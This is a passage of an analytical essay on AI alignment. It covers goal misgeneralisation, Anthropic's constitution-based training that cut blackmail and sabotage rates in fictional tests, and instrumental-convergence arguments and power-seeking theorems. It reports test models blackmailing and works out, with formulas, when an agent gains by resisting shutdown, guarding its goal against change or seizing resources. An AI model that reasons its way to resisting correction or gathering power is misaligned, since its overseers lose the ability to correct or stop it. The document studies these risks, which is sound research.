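Goal misgeneralisation can leave a system with the wrong goal even if its reward is correct, as with the assistant that learned to empty the waiting-room chairs. In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned a game in which it used keys to open chests. According to Thorstad's summary, the agent came to pursue keys as a goal alongside opening chests. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

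Suppose each key opens one chest, and a training level has three keys and six chests. An agent whose goal is to collect keys will do as well as one whose only goal is to open chests, because both need all three keys. In a level with six keys and three chests, three keys are useless, but the key-collecting agent will go after them anyway. It still navigates competently, so its failure is different from that of an agent that gets lost in a new level. In a second example from Thorstad's paper, an agent trained where trees were abundant learned to chop them as fast as possible, which caused deforestation in other environments.

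Thorstad thinks such failures become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations. More varied training should help, since a few levels with spare keys would have exposed the wrong goal in the experiment. When he described the key-collecting strategy to GPT-4o, it explained that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because only opened chests score points. This explanation is less reassuring, because a model can describe a mistake correctly and still make it.

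Anthropic's Claude 4 models were first trained on a vast range of text, but nearly all their later training in harmlessness consisted of conversations. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models working with tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in that early training and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This looks more like a gap in training than a fully formed wrong goal. In both cases, though, good behaviour in the training situations did not show what the system would do elsewhere.

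### Written constitutions

Developers now both write values down and have models learn them. They write a long document in ordinary language about how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, and use language models to help turn it into training material. Words such as "harm" and "honest" in these documents get much of their meaning from what the model has already learned about people, just as shared norms supply the unwritten terms of an employment contract.

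OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution balance rules and judgement differently. The Model Spec relies heavily on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank a user's. It also marks some behaviour as a default that developers or users may change. Anthropic's constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly explains what Anthropic wants and why, and leaves the model to weigh the considerations. The difference is one of degree, because the Model Spec also explains its purposes and the constitution also sets priorities.

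Suppose the hospital tells its assistant not to reveal waiting times, and a patient with chest pain asks whether to stay or go elsewhere. An assistant that strictly ranked instructions by source would follow the hospital's instruction over the patient's request. An assistant that used its judgement might decide that the hospital never meant the instruction to cover emergencies. Rules make behaviour easier to predict and check, but, as with the wishes made to the Outcome Pump, following their literal wording can produce results nobody wanted. A model that uses judgement can handle cases nobody foresaw, but only if it has learned to judge well, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a particular decision followed the document.

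A long document can also contradict itself or leave cases out. Its writers could check for these faults by giving several models the document along with invented dilemmas in which two clauses conflict. If the models reach different verdicts and can each cite the document in support, it probably doesn't settle the case. Agreement would be weaker evidence that it does, because models trained on similar text may fill a gap with the same mistaken assumption.

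The model that interprets the document can introduce errors too. For one set of training examples, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write difficult situations based on sections of the constitution, draft responses, and then rewrite the responses to fit the section more closely. They used Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. They also tried selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used to score responses in training. This worked worse than prompting a language model to check for misconduct, which they attributed to the preference model being poor at judging appropriate behaviour in these situations. A model that misinterprets honesty could pass on its error in the same way, while everyone involved believed they were following the text.

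### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of getting Claude to act on such a document. Their main measure was the average rate of misconduct in three kinds of fictional scenario, which gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process:

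| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| AI behaves well and reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The roughly 10,000 examples behind the 15% figure had little effect, even though the AI resisted temptation in every one. To get better examples, the researchers told the model to do things like be transparent and let humans make the final decision. They removed these instructions before training. The model behaved equally well in both sets, but in the better set it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations instead of just ignoring the harmful option. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when every set had 8,000 examples,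 so the number of examples probably doesn't explain the difference.

The advice examples are the most interesting because they look so little like the test. In one, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but declines to pick a figure, and suggests involving operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators in the decision. The AI in these examples has no tools and no stake of its own in the outcome, but training on them improved its conduct when it had both. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, and the misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the final rewrite against the constitution.

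This is evidence that moral understanding can influence action, which would be surprising if the strongest version of the knowing-against-caring objection were true. It doesn't establish that the model acts for the reasons it gives. In these examples, the model gives its reasons in explanations to the user, and the researchers had switched off its separate reasoning trace. Training on thoughtful explanations might give a model better motives, or it might teach the model more thoroughly what kind of character to play. The difference would matter to the hospital only if the assistant stopped playing that character in some unfamiliar situation.

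The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution, written in forms such as blog posts and academic papers, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of this material cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Many of the stories describe a character's decisions and state of mind, but the researchers don't know whether this matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have the same effect.

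Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the models had partly internalised the text and weren't just reciting it. But larger document sets also reduced blackmail, so the amount of training may explain some of the connection. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. In another experiment, the benefits of the documents persisted after reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

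Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and a company that writes both the training examples and the test can make the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, so its low blackmail rate was a poor guide to how it behaves in general. Kutasov and colleagues warn against this kind of training because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action.

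They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training tasks that encourage it. Developers would still have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. A model that has read thousands of documents about honesty may then train on programming tasks where cheating earns a higher score, and that score is again an explicit objective that omits part of what the developers want.

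## Why almost any goal seems to call for survival and resources

Developers who find that they have trained an assistant towards the wrong goal can retrain it or switch it off if it lets them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a capable machine would usually have a reason to resist. He used the example of a chess-playing robot because it sounds harmless. Unless its designers were very careful, he wrote, the robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, all without being programmed to do so. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

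### The argument in steps

Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis, which has two parts. Bostrom first claims that achieving certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that these instrumental goals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list consists of self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The argument for each runs roughly as follows:

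1. The agent has a final goal that depends on what happens later.
2. It chooses whatever actions it expects to serve that goal best, and it understands its situation well enough to predict their effects.
3. It is more likely to achieve the goal if it has some asset, such as continued operation or more money. The same is true of agents with a wide range of other goals.
4. It can do something to secure that asset, and doing so helps the goal more than it hinders it.
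5. No other available action serves the goal better.
6. Therefore, the agent acts to secure the asset.

Russell imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch the coffee. In his lecture slides, the robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it can't do so if it's dead, and that it must therefore disable its off switch. In Scientific American, he added that the robot might even kill people who could interfere. On his account, the robot's wish to survive follows from having a purpose, and is neither innate nor something people put there.

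The third line follows from the first two only with extra assumptions. The robot must be able to reach the switch, and disabling it must not hinder the robot's goal more than it helps. *No coffee if dead* mentions two more assumptions, that nobody has taken measures to prevent this behaviour and that the robot understands it can't bring the coffee if it is off. An ordinary coffee machine doesn't understand this, so it does nothing when someone reaches for the plug.

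### Self-preservation

Suppose the robot will deliver the coffee with probability p if it keeps running. If someone shuts it down, the coffee still arrives with probability p₀, because somebody else may fetch it. Shutdown comes with probability q. The robot can prevent it for certain, but the effort lowers its chance of success by c. Its two options are then worth:

Accept: (1 − q)p + qp₀

Resist: p − c

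Subtracting the first from the second gives q(p − p₀) − c, so resistance pays when

q(p − p₀) > c

The left-hand side is the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the harm a shutdown would do to the goal. Small changes to the story can reverse the answer:

| Situation | p | p₀ | q | c | q(p − p₀) | Does resistance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is likely to fetch the coffee | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Yes |
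| A successor would finish the job | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | No |
| Shutdown will come only after delivery | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | No |
| Shutdown is unlikely | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | No |
| Resistance is costly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | No |
| The goal includes being switched off | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.40 | No |

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a stronger claim by Russell. He describes a toy Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell says the best policy includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would switch the agent off. He calls this a simple mathematical observation.

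The argument is correct if pressing the button has no downside, because any chance of a shutdown is then reason enough to press it. But suppose pressing it takes one time step, the coffee is otherwise certain to arrive, and the agent's discount factor is 0.99. The delay then reduces the coffee's value by 1%, so the agent leaves the human alone unless the chance of a shutdown is above 1%. The agent can still have a reason to disable someone, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely a shutdown is and how much value the delay loses.

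Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, replied that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and people can then turn it off. The French site Parlons Futur reprints the exchange. LeCun is right about what happens after delivery, when p₀ equals p. A short task also leaves little time for anyone to interfere. If the chance of a shutdown is 1 in 1,000 each minute, then q is about 0.005 for a five-minute errand and 0.76 for a 24-hour task. With p and p₀ as in the first row of the table, the left-hand side is 0.004 for the errand and 0.61 for the 24-hour task. But his reply doesn't apply to a goal that never ends, such as keeping a hospital's average wait low.

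Goals that someone else will complete are a more surprising exception. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a weaker AI that gives way to a stronger one with the same goals. Here p₀ is higher than p, so the weaker AI has a reason to welcome its own shutdown. Copies can have a similar effect, depending on the goal. One spare robot is enough to make sure that the coffee arrives, but two chess-playing robots can play twice as many games as one, so losing either would still halve the number of games.

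This exception applies only if the successor shares the agent's goal. If the hospital replaces its assistant with a newer model that also minimises the average wait, the old one loses almost nothing. But if the managers replace it because they have realised that the average wait was the wrong objective, they will give the new model a different objective, and p₀ will be low by the old assistant's standard. So the exception protects people least when they need to correct a wrong objective.

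The cost of resistance includes the risk of failure. Suppose resisting works with probability s, and a failed attempt leads to certain shutdown. Ignoring other costs, the robot does better by resisting only if

s > 1 − q

A robot that expects to be shut down with probability 0.05 would need to be more than 95% sure that resisting would succeed. Most weak systems would do better to cooperate. As a system becomes more capable, its chance of resisting successfully may rise, and the goal that once favoured cooperation could then favour resistance. Good behaviour while resistance is hopeless is therefore poor evidence of what the system would do later.

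An agent can also reduce the chance of a shutdown without fighting anyone. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) treats the possibility that people will override an agent as a discount on the value of any goal that needs the agent to keep operating. If an action would recover more of that value than it uses up, the agent has an incentive to take it. Otherwise the agent has only what Clark calls a "regret". The action that uses up the least might be to comply, become indispensable, or influence the people who make the decision. Hospital managers would be happy for their assistant to avoid replacement by doing good work, but less happy if it made itself impossible to remove.

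Clark argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare doesn't eliminate this incentive. Such a goal rules out killing the people who hold the off switch, but it may still allow the agent to prevent them from ever using it. His argument assumes that the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. An agent that thought people might have a good reason to switch it off would have to take that into account.

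Omohundro's short version of the argument, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), leaves out most of these complications. He argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play while switched off, you should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends, while people at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object. The argument is right for a chess robot with nothing to lose by staying on, but it is harder to establish whether a given system is in that position.

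The formula doesn't cover an agent with a survival drive, which would place some value on its own existence whether or not the coffee arrived. Bostrom thinks people have such a drive but artificial agents need not. A promise that a successor will finish the job should satisfy an agent that cares only about the job, but it might not satisfy one with a survival drive.

### Keeping the same goal

An agent whose goal is changed keeps running but works for something else. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro says the chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. A change of goal can be worse than a shutdown. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an arsonist giving an agent that loves books the goal of burning them. If the agent were switched off, it would no longer protect any books,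 but with its new goal it would destroy them.

Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival for software agents. They can move between bodies and make exact duplicates of themselves, so losing a particular machine may not matter to them. But a duplicate with a different goal would not help achieve the original one. This reasoning applies only to final goals. An agent should drop an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better way to achieve the final one, so the coffee robot should stop heading for a café that has closed.

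There are exceptions here too, where an agent has reason to change its final goals. If other agents can inspect its goals, it may benefit from adopting a final goal of keeping its promises, because they will then make deals with it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar case, in which an agent comes to value retaliation for its own sake so that its threats are credible. An agent might also have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to justify. Bostrom compares these cases with some human changes of goal. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, even if they don't yet.

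An agent may also accept a change to its goal to avoid something worse. Omohundro suggests that a system with very little money might take payment to promote a marketer's products if it would otherwise be shut down. Suppose the hospital's assistant expects to achieve 100 units of its old goal if left alone, 60 if it accepts a revised goal and 10 if the managers replace it. If refusing the revision gives it a 50% chance of being replaced, refusal is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, so it accepts. If the chance were 40%, refusal would be worth 64, so it would refuse.

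### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) objects that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. It distinguishes means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, having good reasons for the end itself. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality. An agent violates means-rationality if it has a goal and fails to take the means that the goal requires. But an agent that drops its goal no longer has it, so dropping it is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has.

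A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and does something else the next morning. According to the paper, she is never irrational. The critic thinks she is irrational on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing the button.

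Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for people to ensure they will later lack the means to achieve their goals, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian fails on the second day, she fails at something that is no longer her goal.

Whether this exception holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose Omohundro's robot can play 10 games of chess today and 10 tomorrow. If it lets someone change its goal tonight, it will play 15 games of checkers tomorrow instead. Three ways of counting give different results:

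| What the robot counts | Keep chess | Switch to checkers | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess games today | 10 | 10 | No preference |
| All chess games, today and tomorrow | 20 | 10 | Keep chess |
| Games of whatever it wants to play on the day | 20 | 25 | Switch |

A robot that counts all chess games judges the future by its present goal, even though its goal may have changed by then. An expected-utility maximiser with a utility function over future chess works this way, and the critic is right about such an agent. Allowing the change has lower expected utility when the robot chooses, even if the robot would be content with checkers afterwards. The third robot has the opposite problem, because it has a reason to give itself the easiest goal it can find.

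In the discussion, Southan says that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more likely and is usually rational. The paper claims only that dropping a goal isn't irrational, and he doesn't predict what any AI will do. A commenter argues that developers will probably build agents that judge the future by their present goals, because people roughly do this and current models seem to do it a bit too. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it relies on evidence about the minds we know, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted an argument that would also hold for very alien minds.

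So the objection narrows the argument but doesn't make goal preservation unlikely. An AI that manages a hospital for years has to care now about next year's waiting times, or it would never train staff or order equipment. Training an AI to plan this way may well produce an agent that judges next year's outcomes by its current goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, also finds that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's desires to some extent, even when they are picked at random.

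### Self-improvement

A better algorithm helps with everything an agent does from then on, which is why Omohundro expected agents to seek improvements. It follows that the reason is strongest for agents with a lot left to do. Suppose the hospital's assistant could stop work for 10 days to become 5% more productive. If it has T days left, the improvement pays when

1.05 × (T − 10) > T

which means that T must be more than 210 days. The coffee robot, with five minutes left, has no reason to study anything.

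Omohundro points out that self-improvement also puts an agent's goal at risk, because a small mistake in rewriting its own code could leave it pursuing the wrong thing for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects agents to study themselves carefully first and to make their goals explicit. An agent that couldn't verify that a change would preserve its goal might do better to leave its code alone, even if the change would make it more capable.

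Omohundro also expects self-improving agents to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, and other agents could charge for every leg. Bostrom is more cautious. He argues that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone ready to exploit them, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain.

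Designers might try to stop an agent from modifying itself by blocking access to its code or giving it a strong aversion to changing that code. Omohundro doubts that either would work on a sufficiently capable system, which might build another program to do what it can't do itself, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve that. He seems right if the agent is averse only to editing one particular piece of code. But an agent averse to the result, a more capable system pursuing its goal without permission, would also be averse to these workarounds. Designers would then have to specify that result well enough to cover every way of producing it.

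### Resources and bounded goals

Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (the energy available to do work). Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. The instrumental convergence page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares such resources to fuel, which almost all drivers need to refill sometimes, whatever their destination. The comparison also suggests a limit, since someone driving only to the next street can get there on the fuel already in the tank.

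An agent that is switched off can usually do nothing more for its goal, whereas one with fewer resources is only less effective. An agent's reason to gather more resources therefore depends on how much they would help and how hard they are to get. According to Bostrom, an agent may do better not to gather resources if it has no easy way to acquire them or turn them into something useful, and one that arrives late may find that competitors have already taken everything. The way an agent acquires resources matters too. Money would help the coffee robot, but it can already buy a cup with the change it was given, and if it robbed the till, the police would probably stop it before it got the coffee.

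He thinks these limits would mostly disappear for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once it could build a spacecraft that copied itself, it could settle much of the observable universe for roughly the effort of building the first one. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra matter to build defences for the planet and computers to calculate how best to run it.

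Bostrom thinks a goal with an upper limit, such as making 32 paperclips, might not remove the incentive to acquire resources. After making the 32 paperclips, an expected-utility maximiser could use more resources to check that there really were 32 and that each met the specification, and then check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as nothing else had higher expected utility.

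Suppose there is a 10% chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each round of checks halves it. The first round raises the chance of success by 0.05, the second by 0.025, the third by 0.0125 and the fourth by 0.00625. If each round carries a penalty equivalent to a 0.01 drop in the chance of success, the agent stops after three. With no penalty, it never stops. With a bounded goal, the incentive therefore shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, and even a small penalty can outweigh it.

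A drawback deters the agent only if it matters to the agent's own goal. If that goal mentions only paperclips, the agent has no reason to save electricity that the hospital pays for. People might still notice the extra computers and interfere, and for an ordinary system that risk probably outweighs gaining a millionth of a percentage point of certainty. The risk would matter less to a system powerful enough to ignore people, so bounded goals are less reassuring for the systems that would be most dangerous.

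Designers could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. One round of checks would then be enough. But a plan that took over a factory to run a million checks would also meet the threshold, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the modest plan. A penalty for using resources would give it a reason. LessWrong Wiki mentions the goal of using as few resources as possible as another exception to Omohundro's drives. But the penalty would also be a written objective, so it could leave out things people value.

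A deadline might do more to limit these incentives. If the goal is to have coffee on the desk at nine o'clock, nothing the robot does after nine can make success more likely, so it gains nothing then from staying on or having more resources. Until nine, it still has whatever reasons the formula gives it to seek both. Many jobs people want AI agents to do, such as running a hospital department, have no such deadline. Omohundro and Bostrom did not try to measure how wide a range of goals creates these incentives, but mathematicians have since tried to for simplified agents.

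## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that survival and resources help with almost any goal, but neither measured the share of goals for which this is true. Researchers who have tried to measure it mostly use Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each other state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In these models a goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number, so "almost any goal" means a large share of the possible reward functions.

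### Four outcomes

Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot must enter one of them and stay there for good. The robot is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. If the rewards for the four outcomes come independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero, so each outcome has a one in four chance of being the best. Shutdown is therefore best for a quarter of reward functions, and the corridor for three-quarters. With n rooms, shutdown would be best for 1/(n + 1) of reward functions.

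The corridor is usually the better choice because it has three chances of containing the best outcome and shutdown has one. This is true even though nothing in the example makes the robot value survival.

If the robot discounts future rewards, the reward for the step it spends in the corridor also affects which choice is best. When all the rewards, including the corridor's, are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability 1/2 − γ/4, where γ is the discount factor. This probability is 27.5% for γ = 0.9 and approaches 50% as γ approaches 0, where only the next step's reward counts.

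The reward lost by avoiding shutdown matters more. If avoiding shutdown lowered a patient robot's reward by 0.3 permanently, shutdown would be best for about 55% of reward functions.

### Turner and colleagues' theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalised this kind of count. They define the power an agent has in state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

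V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, the robot's power in the corridor is 0.75, the average value of the best of three rooms. Its power when shut down is 0.5 rather than zero, because the definition still counts the robot's reward for being off.

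A symmetry argument then removes the need to choose a distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. In Turner and colleagues' sense, most reward functions favour an option if, whatever the rewards are, at least as many assignments favour it as favour the alternative.

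The argument works when the larger set of possibilities contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as the three rooms contain a copy of shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that, given such symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They also prove that, for most reward functions, an agent maximising its average reward over time does best by heading for the larger set of final states. Such an agent will therefore usually avoid shutdown when shutdown is a single final state.

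Their proof guarantees only "at least half" because it pairs each shuffle that favours shutdown with one that favours some other state. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), raised this bound to at least three-quarters in a toy process much like the junction. Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

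These results concern optimal policies and don't establish that any training process would find one. They also compare options that are equally easy to take. When avoiding shutdown is harder than accepting it, the rooms no longer contain an exact copy of the shutdown option, and shutdown can be optimal for more reward functions than avoiding it is.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that only this conjecture, not the theorems, implies a danger to humanity. In the theorems, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and it might use that power to save the whales. Getting rid of people could even reduce its options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. He is right that the theorems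 don't show that agents would try to take over. But a hospital that has given its assistant the wrong objective has a problem even if the assistant does nothing more than avoid shutdown.

### Whether shuffled goals predict anything

The count depends on treating shutdown as a single state. Thorstad imagines replacing it with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine lasting states and the corridor still has three rooms, Dreamland contains the best outcome for three-quarters of reward functions, so we should expect most agents to go there.

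Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then designers would have an easy fix: offer agents a Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but he points out that it gives up predicting behaviour by counting states.

The second answer seems better to me, and it can still use some counting. If Dreamland's states are equally good under every goal, Dreamland is effectively one outcome and is best only a quarter of the time. But someone then has to judge which differences real agents are likely to care about, because symmetry alone can't determine that.

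Thorstad also questions what shuffled goals show about an actual agent. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Only six of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes rank helping her first. It doesn't follow that he is likely to harm her, and adding more crimes to the list would lower that share without making him more likely to do so.

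The shuffles matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other goals. Suppose that 95% of the time, training produces a goal that favours accepting shutdown, and the rest of the time it produces a random shuffle. The agent then avoids shutdown in 0.05 × 0.75, or about 4%, of cases. If training succeeds only 20% of the time, the figure is 60%. Thorstad calls the theorems "designer-neutral" because they assume little about the people who build the agent. That makes them general, but a forecast also requires an estimate of how often designers succeed.

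### Imperfect and trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to agents that don't choose optimally. The agent only has to be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing some parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others. Suppose the robot usually picks the best of the four final outcomes but sometimes picks a worse one. Averaged over all 24 shuffles, it picks each outcome equally often, so it avoids shutdown three-quarters of the time. A robot that always picked the worst outcome would do the same. The count therefore doesn't depend on the robot being clever or on its options being useful to it. The count would differ for a robot that tossed a coin at the junction, because changing its rewards wouldn't redirect it.

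Turner and Tadepalli speculate that advanced reinforcement learning could produce agents with internal goals, and that different reward settings would produce different goals. If so, they expect most settings to train agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this speculation needs its own argument. He also thinks the agents in these models are "wise fools", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against it. Current systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so he thinks anyone who expects a more capable system to ignore such reasons has to explain why.

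Turner himself argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes how a trained agent thinks but does not necessarily become its goal. If he is right, the best policy for a reward function may be a poor guide to how an agent trained on it will behave.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, model the effect of training. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals consistent with the rewards in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

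Training may leave this question open, as the junction example shows. Suppose the robot has learned that one room is worth 0.8, but has never encountered shutdown or the other two rooms. If the unknown rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for (1 − 0.8³)/3, or about 16%, of the goals compatible with its training. This is less than a quarter because the robot knows of one good alternative.

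If training had instead covered shutdown and fixed its reward at 0.9, shutdown would be best whenever all three rooms were worth less than 0.9. This is true of 0.9³, or about 73%, of compatible goals. Changing what training covers can therefore reverse the result. Both percentages also depend on weighting all compatible goals equally, whereas real training may favour some.

### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

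Unlike the junction, an earlier model includes resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a universe into regions. At each step, an agent splits its resources among the regions, and its options in each region depend on what it allocates there. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that causes no permanent loss of resources and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal plan, then some optimal plan takes resources from that region. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes some.

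The same can be true of a region the agent cares about. Let u be the most it can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, u′ what it can achieve elsewhere with them, and Δ the largest difference that the region's own state can make to its utility. Every optimal plan takes resources from the region if

u′ > u + Δ

For example, suppose the hospital's assistant can achieve 100 without the canteen's electricity and 130 with it. If the state of the canteen makes a difference of less than 30 to the assistant, it is certain to take some electricity. But the theorem guarantees only that it will take at least one action that yields new resources, and the amount might be very small.

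The paper's *Bit Universe* gives a more drastic result. Each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting more than others. If the region where people live doesn't count towards that goal, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent destroys all the region's digits or all but one. If the region does count, the agent still turns almost every digit there into a 1 or destroys it.

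Thorstad finds it unsurprising that an agent treats things badly when it doesn't care about them. He gives the example of grinding coffee beans with little concern for their welfare. He also sees no reason why designers would give the human region a low weight. With a high weight, resources would flow into the region instead of out of it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that people would still be unhappy if the agent cared about their region, because what they want is complicated and the agent would push the region to an extreme. Even if the agent cares a great deal about the human region, that doesn't help people much if it cares only about the number of 1s there. Thorstad answers that the theorems don't establish that people would be unhappy. That conclusion depends on the agent's objective being wrong, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results on incomplete objectives are more useful on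 that point.

He also suggests simple fixes, such as multiplying the utility of each action by the estimated probability q that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. An action worth 130 with a q of 0.5 would score 65 and rank below a safe one worth 100. This might work well for an ordinary system, but a powerful optimiser would tend to find actions whose q had been greatly overestimated.

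Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent could take the Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere. They are replying to the suggestion that such machines would leave people alone because resources are abundant elsewhere. The agent would leave the Earth's resources alone only if taking them used up more than it gained, which they consider implausible when sunlight alone supplies about 10⁷ joules per square metre of land each day. For the same reason, they expect an indifferent agent to trade with people only while trade brings in more than force would.

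The paper acknowledges that no real agent could calculate the optimal plan, so its model can't show when a limited agent would start seeking power. The model also treats the agent as separate from the universe it acts on, so it represents the agent's survival only crudely.

### Desires drawn at random

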